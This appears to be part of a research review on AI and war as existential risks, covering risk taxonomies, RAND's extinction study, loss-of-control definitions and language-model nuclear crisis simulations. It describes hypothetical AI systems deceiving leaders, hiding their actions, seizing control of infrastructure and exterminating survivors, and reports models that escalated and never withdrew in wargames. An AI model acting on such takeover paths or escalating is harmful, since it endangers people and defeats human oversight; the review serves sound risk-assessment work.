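The merger moved nuclear war into the entry for conflict, but engineered pandemics and AI-designed weapons still appear elsewhere on the list. Conflict's fifth place therefore does not reflect all the harm that peace could prevent. The ranking also depends heavily on AI. 80,000 Hours says that if it gave no weight to future generations or animals but still expected transformative AI by 2030, risks from AI and biology would plausibly remain at the top. Since April 2025 it has not actively investigated problems unrelated to advanced AI, so new evidence on a topic such as nuclear winter might take a long time to affect conflict's rank.

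The organisation draws on advice from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, among others. But its list ranks problems by how much good an additional person could do, and a funder deciding where an additional million dollars would do the most good could reasonably rank war differently.

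## AI risks in which war itself is the catastrophe

80,000 Hours lists war and AI as separate problems, but many researchers count war among the dangers of AI. AI could start a war, fight in one, or be the enemy. A label such as "AI catastrophe" doesn't specify whether anyone would survive. "P(doom)", a popular shorthand for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes a doomsday, is similarly ambiguous. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people who give a figure mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

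### War on lists of AI risks

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute name four core risks from advanced AI: loss of control, misuse, war and lock-in. Despite the paper's title, they define only loss of control by its link to extinction, which they think it would probably cause. They define war as AI-related conflict between great powers that causes "catastrophic harm", without setting a minimum number of deaths. A war that killed five million people would presumably qualify, even though more than 99.9% of humanity would survive it.

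They separately list racing to build powerful AI as a factor that makes all four risks worse. So war is an outcome on their list, while the rivalry that might lead to it is closer to a risk factor.

Barnett and Scher also rate the level of each risk under four possible responses to advanced AI. The table shows their ratings for loss of control and war.

| Response to advanced AI | Loss of control | War |
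|---|---|---|
| Countries build the means to halt AI development, then halt it | Low | Low |
| The US government races to build advanced AI first | High | High |
| Governments regulate private companies lightly | High | Medium |
| Rival states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects | Medium | High |

Light regulation is rated high for loss of control and medium for war, while threats of sabotage have the reverse ratings, so choosing between them depends partly on how often a war would cause extinction. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "medium" means a 10% chance and "high" means 20%, and that loss of control kills everyone in 80% of cases. If war also killed everyone in 80% of cases, both responses would carry about a 24% risk of extinction, ignoring any overlap. If only 1% of such wars killed everyone, the risk would be about 16% with light regulation and 8% with threats of sabotage,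 a twofold difference that readers would miss if they treated the two columns as equally bad. Barnett and Scher consider both responses reckless.

*Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* uses a higher threshold. It covers existential risks that arise from human decisions, such as an extinction-level war that people wage using aligned AI, meaning AI that pursues the goals they intend. This example meets the threshold by definition, but the term "extinction-level" does not explain how a war would kill everyone.

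*Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, by Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, considers two ways in which military AI might cause a global catastrophe, a lower bar than extinction. One is an attack by swarms of lethal autonomous weapons, though the paper also discusses what might stop states from building or using them. The other is the use of AI in or against nuclear forces, which could make escalation more likely. In the nuclear case, AI would affect whether the war happened, but the number of survivors would still depend mainly on the warheads and the resulting soot.

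### Stories in which almost everyone dies

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) presents five stories of how AI could lead to omnicide, which it defines as the killing of all or almost all humans. It classifies each case by who, if anyone, intended to kill.

| Who intends to kill | What happens | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots take over the economy, and solar panels and other infrastructure replace farmland | Most of the remaining people starve or die of other side effects |
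| States | Drone fleets respond to border violations with automatic counterattacks | A world war kills almost everyone |
| Institutions | A robotics company fighting governments releases a pathogen | Most people die |
| Individuals | Groups that want humanity gone rehearse their attack in simulated worlds | Most or all people die |
| AI | AI systems win a war and later use living things, including people, as raw material | The AI systems exterminate the survivors |

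Conflict matters in several of these stories, but the war between states does not clearly meet the extinction threshold. "Almost everyone" could mean 99% of humanity, which would leave 80 million people alive.

The path to that war begins when countries come to need each other less. Robots do more of the mining, farming and manufacturing, so trade declines and becomes less effective as a tool of diplomacy. States then replace soldiers with drones, and eventually let AI systems command fleets of tens of millions because people are too slow to coordinate them. To look tough in negotiations, leaders program the fleets to attack automatically if a rival crosses certain lines. Each counterattack crosses another line and triggers a larger response. Leaders who want to stop find it difficult in practice, and backing down makes them look weak. The machines can keep fighting even as a country's people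 die out.

Automation therefore removes the check that Arden Koehler and Stephen Clare expected to stop a conventional war. Drones do not desert, and they can keep carrying out orders after the government that issued them no longer exists.

But this scenario still doesn't explain how the war would kill everyone rather than almost everyone. A fleet programmed to defend a border would not be directed to search for people on a remote island in a neutral country. Extinction would require either that somebody had ordered the fleet to kill people everywhere, or that the effects of its weapons reached places that nobody attacked.

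The robotics company's pathogen could spread that far, but the company's leaders want to win and survive. They have vaccinated their own staff and hope to bargain with the vaccine. If the vaccine works and the company has more than 5,000 employees, those employees alone could keep the number of survivors above the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold for extinction.

The groups in the story about individuals set out to kill everyone, and their attack kills most or all people. The story about AI shows how extermination could follow a war that left survivors. Two AI systems seize control of the internet and many of the world's robots, then announce that they are the new government. A minority of people side with them, and a global war kills a large part of humanity. The survivors live pleasantly at first under the victors' rule, but the AI systems are secretly building a robot workforce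 that can run the economy without people. Once they no longer need anyone, they begin turning the living world into material and fuel for new machines.

When categories overlap, Critch and Tsimerman choose the first that fits, and states come before AI. A war that states began and an AI finished could therefore count as omnicide by states, even if the AI alone had decided to kill the survivors. They also treat a killing as intentional even if somebody meant to kill only some of the victims. These rules are a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but they do not show whether the original war would have caused extinction.

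### RAND's extinction study

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the American research organisation RAND, examined how an AI might kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, said his team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered.

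They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They also excluded global catastrophes and societal collapse that fell short of extinction, so we can learn little from their results about unrecoverable collapse. They gave no probability of extinction because they doubted that such forecasts help people make policy.

The study considers three methods: nuclear war, pathogens and heating the planet. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the study at length, lists three ways that AI might lead to nuclear war. A government might deliberately include AI in its decisions about nuclear weapons. AI might deceive leaders with political messages or manipulated technical data. Or it might gain unauthorised control of nuclear systems through a cyberattack.

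Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. There are too few warheads to target everyone directly or irradiate all usable farmland. Attacking the places with the most to burn would still produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons.

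That finding applies to existing arsenals. According to The Debrief, Geist, another RAND researcher, said in a panel discussion that a country could probably build an arsenal that could cause extinction through fallout and other effects "if it really wanted to", but it would need more and bigger bombs.

The team was less confident about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. A disease would have to kill more than 99.99994% of people to leave fewer than 5,000. However, he thinks a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI could spread it quickly around the world.

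The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves. An AI would need robots or human helpers to infect them or kill them in some other way, after the pandemic had killed most of the people who kept its power supply and computers running. The team could not determine whether pathogens posed a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

The third method came closest to disproving the hypothesis. The team did not think that an AI could cause extinction by speeding up ordinary climate change, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer says that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team calls this a true extinction threat but was unsure how AI would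 help to bring it about. An AI would have to organise production on an enormous scale and hide it from international monitoring.

The three findings suggest that the methods most useful in a war are not the most likely to cause extinction. States already plan to fight with nuclear weapons, but a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Heating the whole planet might kill everyone, but it would make little sense in a war because it would take a long time and destroy the attacker's own country. A state might threaten to do it as a deterrent, but would have no reason to do it in secret.

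The methods could also work together. The team suggests that a pathogen might not have to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear weapons then hit the surviving population centres. If 1% of humanity survived the pathogen, 80 million people would remain. To kill them all, each of 12,000 warheads would have to kill about 6,700 people. That would be easy in a crowded town but very hard among scattered farms. The team adds that even a viable group of survivors would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

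### The four capabilities

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need all of the following to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it, and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

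The four requirements are unlikely to be independent, so listing them separately can make the danger sound smaller than it is. An AI that could persuade thousands of people to help it could probably also get them to connect it to factories and power plants. If an AI had an independent 50% chance of meeting each requirement, its chance of meeting all four would be about 6%, but if any AI that met one also met the others, the chance would still be 50%. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI that meets all four, perhaps unintentionally.

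The first requirement, intent to cause extinction, is also open to question. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about AI, the victors want to keep their companies going, and people happen to be useful as raw material. In their story with no intent to kill, machines cover farmland because this is more profitable than growing food. An AI might therefore make the Earth uninhabitable without aiming to cause human extinction, just as people have wiped out other species by clearing land. The RAND team argues that extinction is implausible in its three scenarios unless somebody intends it. This argument is convincing for a secret programme to manufacture greenhouse gases, but the scenarios did not include gradual loss of farmland.

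Vermeer does not think the remaining risk justifies shutting down AI development, because people highly value its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving surveillance for pandemics. These measures would help whether the attacker was an AI or a state. He also supports research on AI safety, partly because it would reduce less extreme but more certain harms.

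### Control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on extinction risks, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that nobody can confidently predict which methods a much more intelligent AI would choose, and that the RAND study gave no reason for considering only three. One reader reasonably asked for a concrete example of another method, but an example would not settle whether a more capable system could find a method that nobody has thought of.

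The Observatory's main objection is that an AI could take control without killing everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German aircraft bombed Rotterdam and killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's nine million inhabitants. If an AI had to kill the same share of humanity, it would kill about a million people, far fewer than died in World War II. It might need little force if it could spread propaganda or hire people with stolen money. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

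Rotterdam is a weak basis for that number. The count excludes soldiers already killed in the invasion, and the bombing worked partly because a German army was there to occupy the country. But the example supports the Observatory's broader argument. In the following years, the occupiers murdered most of the country's Jews, which they could not have done before they controlled it. The number of deaths in a conquest can therefore be a poor guide to what the conqueror does afterwards.

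Another reader defended RAND, pointing out that the study deliberately considered only methods of extinction, and that winning control would not make nuclear weapons more able to kill everyone. The Observatory answered that whoever controls a population can order part of it to kill the rest or to build new weapons, and that an AI would not need to hurry.

Both are right because they answer different questions. RAND asked whether an AI could kill everyone with a particular method while people could still resist, whereas the Observatory asked whether it could first make resistance impossible. The chance of extinction this second way is the chance that an AI takes control multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. If these were 10% and 20%, for example, the risk would be 2%, even if no AI could win a war of extermination while people could still resist.

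The Observatory also found the study more worrying than Vermeer's summary of it. Of the three ways AI might lead to nuclear war, the study treats two, deception and unauthorised control, as serious risks. It does not class them as existential, mainly because a single nuclear winter, while still a global catastrophe, would probably leave survivors.

### Why a state might stop when an AI would not

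States usually fight for things they can get without killing everyone else, such as territory, security or a change of government. A defeated population can work or pay taxes, and a neutral one is often useful for trade. Even genocidal governments have tried to destroy only particular groups, and the killers expected to survive. A state that had won a world war would have no obvious reason to send soldiers to a distant island to kill people who posed no threat.

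Two of RAND's four requirements are particularly hard for a state to meet. A state would rarely aim to kill everyone, and it could not keep operating without people, because it consists of them. If its population died halfway through the attempt, the attempt would normally end.

Autonomous weapons weaken the second obstacle because a state could leave behind machines that kept carrying out its orders, as in the story about drone fleets. But the fighting would probably stop short of extinction unless the machines were ordered to kill people everywhere or a faulty target list had the same effect. Even then, they would need to repair themselves and find fuel for long enough to reach everyone.

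An AI that wanted everyone dead would not stop when its opponents surrendered. The collapse of organised resistance would make it easier to find the remaining communities, which RAND expects an AI would also need to do after a pandemic. It would matter little whether the people in those communities were hostile or knew that a war had taken place.

An AI that won a war would not necessarily want to kill the survivors. If it had fought only to avoid being shut down, it might stop once nobody could shut it down. It might also keep people alive to maintain its computers, as the victors do at first in Critch and Tsimerman's story. The danger would grow later if the AI no longer needed people and wanted the land they lived on, or if it feared that they would build a rival. A peaceful decade after its victory would therefore be weak evidence that people were safe.

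### War or loss of control?

A fight between humanity and an AI could count as both a war and a loss of control. It might have armies, battles and a surrender, like any other war, but it would usually begin because an AI was acting in ways that people could no longer direct or stop, which is how this report defines loss of control. It would not count as a great power war unless great powers were also fighting each other.

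The order of events helps separate the two. In the story about AI, the systems have already escaped human control when the war begins. The war kills a large part of humanity, and the survivors die because of a later decision by the victors. The war was not enough to cause extinction, so it fails the sufficiency test, and loss of control is the better label for the whole catastrophe. If the AI had instead released a pathogen during the fighting that killed everyone, the conflict would also have been extinction-level.

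Loss of control is also broader than war, because it can happen without a fight. People might hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they could no longer take them back. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) warns that the moment of losing control may be hard to identify, and that the harm may come later. A government that waited for an attack might therefore notice the problem only after its best chance to prevent it had passed.

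Classifying a conflict with an AI as a war draws attention to deterrence and negotiation. Deterrence works only if the enemy has something to lose, and negotiation works only if people believe the enemy's promises. An AI that had copied itself to thousands of computers might not be deterred by a threat to any one of them. If the conflict is classified as a loss of control, attention shifts to what happens before the fight. Stix and colleagues recommend restricting where people deploy AI systems, what resources they can reach, and what they have permission to do. They also call for emergency response plans, which could include preparations for a fight.

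The war between drone fleets does not fit well as either a loss of control or an ordinary war. It is a loss of control if leaders cannot stop the machines, but an ordinary war with unusually fast weapons if they could stop them and refuse because they would look weak. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, the war continues for both reasons, and the people under attack would have little way to tell which mattered more.

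### Putting a price on the catastrophe

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works on AI and related risks and classified war under loss of control. They found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI, and 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Four of these end in human extinction and one in a large-scale war.

Stix and colleagues call a loss of control "strict" if it is maximally severe and permanent, as extinction would be, and "bounded" if it does great damage but people can eventually contain it. The war scenario is bounded, as are the other seven that do not end in extinction. Stix and colleagues also give the example of an AI that escalates a military conflict until both sides bomb each other, and they expect such a conflict would usually stay limited to part of the world.

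This does not rule out an AI-driven war that kills everyone, because Stix and colleagues sorted scenarios by their final outcome. A war that ended in extinction would appear under extinction, leaving only wars with survivors in the war category. They acknowledge that it might make sense to record what happened immediately before extinction instead, which could put some of those four scenarios under war or another heading.

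They measure harm in money, which also makes the threshold hard to see. Their scale is logarithmic and runs from 0 to 100, with the top set at $550 trillion, or about $69,000 for each person alive today. Each tenfold increase in cost adds about seven points. If costs rose in proportion to deaths, a war that killed a tenth of humanity would score 93, and one that killed 99% would score 99.97. The scale is useful for comparing a cyberattack with a pandemic, but it barely distinguishes a war that leaves 80 million survivors from one that leaves none. It also doesn't account for whether those survivors would ever rebuild.

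### What official definitions cover

Official documents set much lower thresholds than extinction. Stix and colleagues put the lower limit of bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion, the inflation-adjusted value of a threshold that the US government used in 2011 to identify events of national importance. Their figure for extinction is about 400,000 times higher. A 2022 US law defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm civilisation or set it back worldwide.

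The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to assess and reduce the risk of loss of control, which it defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code classes this as a "systemic risk", meaning one that could significantly affect the EU market and spread widely. Its definition of loss of control doesn't mention war or set a minimum number of deaths. An AI-driven war could fall under that definition only if people had lost the ability to control a model.

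The 2025 International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, uses a narrower definition, which requires AI systems to be outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". A drone fleet that ran for an hour before its commanders could stop it might meet the EU definition but not this one. Stix and colleagues point out that the wording leaves unclear whether a system would count if people could regain control only with great difficulty and at great cost.

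Neither definition covers a war in which AI systems do exactly what their commanders want. Such a war would belong under misuse on a list like the one in *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse*, or under war on Barnett and Scher's list. If a government ordered autonomous weapons to destroy a country and they obeyed, the government would not have lost control of them, however many people they killed.

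## AI and conflict as risk factors for each other

AI can make a war more likely, and a war can make AI more dangerous, so each can be an existential risk factor for the other. Estimating the two effects separately is useful because a policy that reduces one may increase the other. If the United States shared its AI research with China, for example, China would have less reason to fear falling behind, but both governments could then build a dangerous system.

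### Fear of a rival's lead

A government may go to war because it expects to be much weaker later. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies this reasoning to superintelligence, AI that would vastly outperform people at nearly every mental task. Those who want the United States to build it first usually assume it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. For that advantage to be decisive, superintelligence would have to remove the threat of nuclear retaliation, which now protects even the weaker side in a conflict between nuclear powers.

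Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption for the sake of argument and point out that China and Russia could make the same assumption. An American project close to success would then look like a threat to their survival, and they might attack its data centres and chip factories to stop it. They might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited, since the United States would be reluctant to start a nuclear war in response. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

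They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would have little reason to race. The United States might hide its progress, but a project of this size would need so much energy, equipment and staff that other states would probably notice. Or its rivals might believe they could still win, which requires a close race that leaves no time for safety. A close race may therefore be less likely to cause a war but more likely to end in a loss of control.

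Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that the argument is weaker if AI improves armed forces gradually, because other states could then keep up. A government planning a preventive attack would also have to believe that its rival was about to succeed, that bombing would stop the project, and that its own country could bear the retaliation. The Soviet Union did not attack the United States in the late 1940s, when only the Americans had atomic bombs, though it had few means of reaching American factories. These obstacles make a preventive war fairly unlikely, but fear of a rival's lead could still raise tensions and make it easier for war to start in some other way.

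### Less time to decide

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that Cold War leaders avoided disaster partly because they had hours rather than seconds to respond to a crisis. Between 1977 and 1984, American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, nearly three a week, and somebody had to assess each one. If, hypothetically, one such alarm in 10,000 led to a mistaken launch, the chance of at least one over the whole period would be about 11%. If officers had less time to check and the error rate rose to one in 1,000, the chance would be 68%.

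AI could shorten the time leaders have to decide what to do in a crisis. An autonomous weapon might misidentify a target and hit a great power's forces before anyone could intervene. A convincing fake video might show an attack that never happened, and leaders would have to work out quickly whether it was real. But AI could also analyse warning data faster than people can, which would give leaders more time to think. They would lose that benefit if their rivals' weapons became fast enough to cut the warning time by the same amount.

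*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form to keep people in control of the use of nuclear weapons. But AI could still shape the information and options that reach a leader. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that staying in control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A president who personally approves every launch could still start a war by mistake if an AI system misread the radar data.

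A state might also want to automate its nuclear forces because this would remove human choice. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experimental work suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more credible if an automated system backs it, since no leader could lose their nerve at the last moment. But automation would also prevent leaders from calling off an attack triggered by a false alarm.

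### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how large language models behave in international crises. In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, five models made decisions for imaginary countries over two simulated weeks, choosing from 27 actions. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all of the models escalated at first and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes, however, that the models chose peaceful actions more often than escalation and that nuclear attacks were rare.

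Two more experiments followed in 2026. Payne had models play out whole crises against each other, while Jensen and colleagues asked models for single decisions.

| | Whole crises | Single decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash | Eight models from American and Chinese developers |
| Task | Lead one of two rival nuclear powers | Recommend one of five actions to a named nuclear-armed state |
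| Size | 21 games with 329 turns | 76 scenarios in many versions, with five runs of each |
| Nuclear escalation | All three models readily crossed the nuclear threshold, but strategic nuclear attacks were rare | Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers |

In Payne's games, both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced an intention, which did not have to match its action. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the player whose action was replaced knew it was a mistake. No model ever gave in or withdrew, even when losing badly, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than they made the other side back down.

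GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one, while Claude Sonnet 4's win rate fell from 100% without a deadline to 33% with one. Payne describes a model that seemed passive in open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it was about to lose at a deadline. A test without deadlines could have made that model look much safer than it was.

Jensen and colleagues' figures of 8% and 23% include both nuclear threats and nuclear use, and nearly all of the 23% is threats. Threats of nuclear force appeared in 22% of answers from GLM-4.7, the model with the highest rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation most often, in 58%.

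The models often changed their answers. When Jensen and colleagues repeated the same escalation prompt five times, with the options in random order, all five answers matched only 43% of the time. Even a model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would give that answer in all five runs only about 44% of the time, so the models were less erratic than the 43% suggests. But an official who asked only once couldn't tell whether the answer was the model's usual one.

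The models' choices also depended on the country and the wording of the prompt. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* describes an earlier experiment, covering foreign policy more broadly, in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising a nuclear strike as a possible response, three models chose nuclear options more often. They also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) for the finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

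These experiments are a good reason not to rely on a model's advice in a crisis, but they are much weaker evidence of what states would do. A leader who starts a nuclear war may lose their country and family, whereas a model in a simulation loses nothing. Every one of Payne's games produced a winner, which may have made the models more likely to keep fighting, but a real nuclear war might have no winner. Jensen and colleagues offered only five options and had no correct answers to compare the results with, which matters because a nuclear threat might occasionally be the best way to prevent a war.

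We also can't tell whether 23% is high without knowing how people would respond to the same scenarios. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a war game between the United States and China without nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues, the comparison showed that models can be more aggressive than the experts. But a model's advice would cause a war only if a government asked for it, followed it, and would otherwise have acted differently. The experiments measure what a model recommends, but not how likely each of these conditions is.

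### How conflict could make AI more dangerous

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage should also expect it to be hard to control. The system would have to improve extremely quickly to outpace every rival army and AI system, which would leave little time to develop and test new safety methods. A system that could defeat every army would also be very dangerous if its owner lost control of it. Racing to build superintelligence makes the control problem worse by drawing money and researchers away from work on it.

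McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guesses that each year of research on making AI pursue the goals people intend would lower the existential risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point. At that rate, a conflict that led a government to deploy superintelligence five years early would add about five points. But the risk of nuclear war and other disasters builds up with each year of delay, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might prevent them. By McAleese's reasoning, delay reduces total risk only as long as these other dangers add less than about one point per year, which might not be true in a very tense world.

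States might still be able to avoid a race. Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than one in nine likely to do the same.

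That result depends heavily on the value of winning the race. If racing alone were worth 9 points instead of 2, a state would do best to hold back only if it were more than 50% confident that its rival would too. If racing alone were worth more than 10, the state would do best to race whatever its rival did. Katzke and Futerman keep the value low because they expect a race to lead to war, loss of control or an extreme concentration of power at home. A government that considers those dangers remote would assign racing a higher value. War could also start a race without changing the payoffs, because two states that have just fought each other will probably trust each other less to hold back.

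A war could also lead armies to deploy AI hastily. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that a country under pressure might put a system into service before making it safe. The country might then let the system give orders without human approval, especially if a long war had left too few capable officials. If the system behaved dangerously in a war zone, outsiders might not be able to see what was happening or tell whether the AI was responsible. Even if they could, they might have no safe way to reach the computers and shut them down.

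War could instead make commanders more cautious, because an unpredictable weapon can get their own soldiers killed. Kempkey and colleagues recognise this, and add that there would be little reason to cut corners if safe systems performed as well as unsafe ones. Satellite images and AI monitoring might also make war zones easier to observe. The case for this danger is therefore strongest where safety takes time and a country thinks it cannot wait.

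Finally, conflict could end cooperation that would have made AI safer. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe a possible "AI cold war dynamic" that would hinder international coordination, discourage safety precautions and divert resources from other existential risks. They think it could also make armed conflict more likely, so AI risk and conflict could each increase the other.

Researchers disagree about how much cooperation on AI is possible even in peacetime. Katzke and Futerman think that states could verify an agreement not to build superintelligence, because a project to build it would look very different from civilian uses of AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that no one can verify that a model in military use will not make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Both claims could be true, because an inspector can look for a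 huge data centre without predicting how a model would behave in a crisis. An agreement not to build certain systems may therefore be easier to enforce than one to use them safely. Either kind would be hard to maintain during a war, when states would be unlikely to admit each other's inspectors.

### Smaller wars

Most research on AI and war concerns the great powers. Kempkey and colleagues examine how much other conflicts contribute to catastrophic risk, a broader category than existential risk, as AI improves. These conflicts include civil wars, proxy wars and wars between a great power and a weaker state, such as Russia's war in Ukraine. The null hypothesis is that they are a much less important source of catastrophic risk than great power conflict. The alternative is that they are within a factor of ten of great power conflict in importance.

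They divide the question into three sub-hypotheses:

- smaller conflicts make great power war more likely
- smaller conflicts increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism
- smaller conflicts increase the expected harm from loss of control of AI

For great power war, they use two formulas. The first describes a particular conflict that draws in the great powers:

*P* = *R*(conflict) × *R*(involvement) × *R*(escalation) × (1 − *R*(de-escalation))

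*R*(conflict) is how often smaller conflicts occur. The other terms are the chances that great powers join on opposing sides, that this pushes them towards fighting each other directly, and that they fail to defuse the crisis. Because the formula includes the frequency of smaller conflicts, it gives the expected number of great power wars over a period. Kempkey and colleagues instead call the result the probability of a great power war given a smaller conflict.

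When leaders defuse nearly every dangerous crisis between great powers, a small drop in their success rate can greatly increase the risk of war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten smaller conflicts in a decade. Great powers take opposite sides in 30% of them, 10% of those become dangerous, and leaders defuse 95% of the dangerous ones. The expected number of great power wars is then 10 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.015 per decade. If AI lowered the success rate to 90%, that number would double to 0.03.

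The Cold War included dozens of proxy conflicts but no direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues attribute the absence of direct war to crisis management, not to a lack of danger. As evidence, they cite a study of 58 cases in which great powers had committed to defending an ally. The commitment failed to prevent escalation in 41% of them. They also accept that proxies can reduce the danger, because a state that fights through others can deny involvement and keep its aims limited.

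The record is compatible with a substantial risk. If there were 50 such conflicts, each with an independent 5% chance of causing a superpower war, the chance of avoiding one throughout would be about 8%. At 1% each, it would be 61%. A 5% risk per conflict therefore looks too high, but 1% is quite compatible with the record. The count of zero also depends on which countries are considered great powers. Chinese and American soldiers fought each other in Korea, so the Korean War would qualify as a great power war under 80,000 Hours' current list.

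The second formula covers conflicts that make the world more dangerous without drawing in the great powers directly:

*P* = instability effect × rate of great power crises × chance that a crisis becomes a war

An instability effect of 1 means smaller conflicts don't change the risk, and 1.2 means they raise it by a fifth. Kempkey and colleagues judge only whether the effect is above 1, not how large it is.

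The table shows their main findings as AI improves.

| Pathway | Judgement |
|---|---|
| Proxy wars draw in great powers | Somewhat likely to make great power war more likely |
| Disinformation and changing alliances damage trust | Likely to make great power relations less stable |
| Armies test AI weapons in smaller wars | Likely to intensify arms racing, with an uncertain and possibly modest effect on great power war |
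| Fighters bring skills home from war zones | Highly likely to make terrorist attacks succeed more often |
| AI helps terrorists plan attacks | Likely to increase both attempts and successes |
| AI helps armed groups work together | A realistic possibility of more, and more severe, attacks, with low confidence |
| War leads to unsafe use of AI | Plausible, but too speculative to grade |

Much of the evidence on weapons testing comes from Ukraine. One Ukrainian system scans drone footage and identifies about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Kempkey and colleagues are almost certain that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI, but much less sure that this makes great power war more likely. Cheap drones have inflicted heavy losses on massed armoured attacks in Ukraine, and weapons that favour defenders may discourage war. States might also be buying autonomous weapons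 for reasons unrelated to any particular conflict.

Kempkey and colleagues estimate the expected harm from terrorism by multiplying the rate of attempts by the chance of success and the severity of an attack. They expect war zones mainly to raise the chance of success, because fighters learn things there that they could not learn from a manual. They are less confident that attacks will become more severe, because terrorists would still have to obtain materials and deliver a weapon. They think a larger number of smaller conflicts would probably increase the expected harm.

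These grades describe confidence in the direction of an effect, not its size. Something can be "highly likely" to increase and still increase by only 1%. The findings assume that smaller states and armed groups will get access to highly capable AI, but Kempkey and colleagues don't predict when that will happen.

They conclude that the null hypothesis is poorly supported for great power war and terrorism, and that loss of control needs more research. But they did not estimate the risk from great power conflict, so they have no ratio to compare with their factor of ten. They give reasons to doubt the null hypothesis but do not show that it is false.

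Adding their pathways together could also misstate the risk. The spread of military AI appears under both arms racing and terrorism, so the same trend might be counted twice. But some pathways may reinforce each other, and treating those separately would understate the risk. Kempkey and colleagues admit both problems and don't say which is larger.

Still, smaller conflicts might come within a factor of ten by causing only a small share of great power wars. If a tenth of the expected great power wars would not happen without them, they would be responsible for about a tenth of the harm from great power war, before counting terrorism or loss of control. In the second formula, this requires an instability effect of only about 1.11. World War I began as a regional conflict, so a tenth does not seem a demanding standard, though the great powers might have found another reason to fight. Adding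 this harm to the total for great power war would count it twice.

### Structural and accumulative risk

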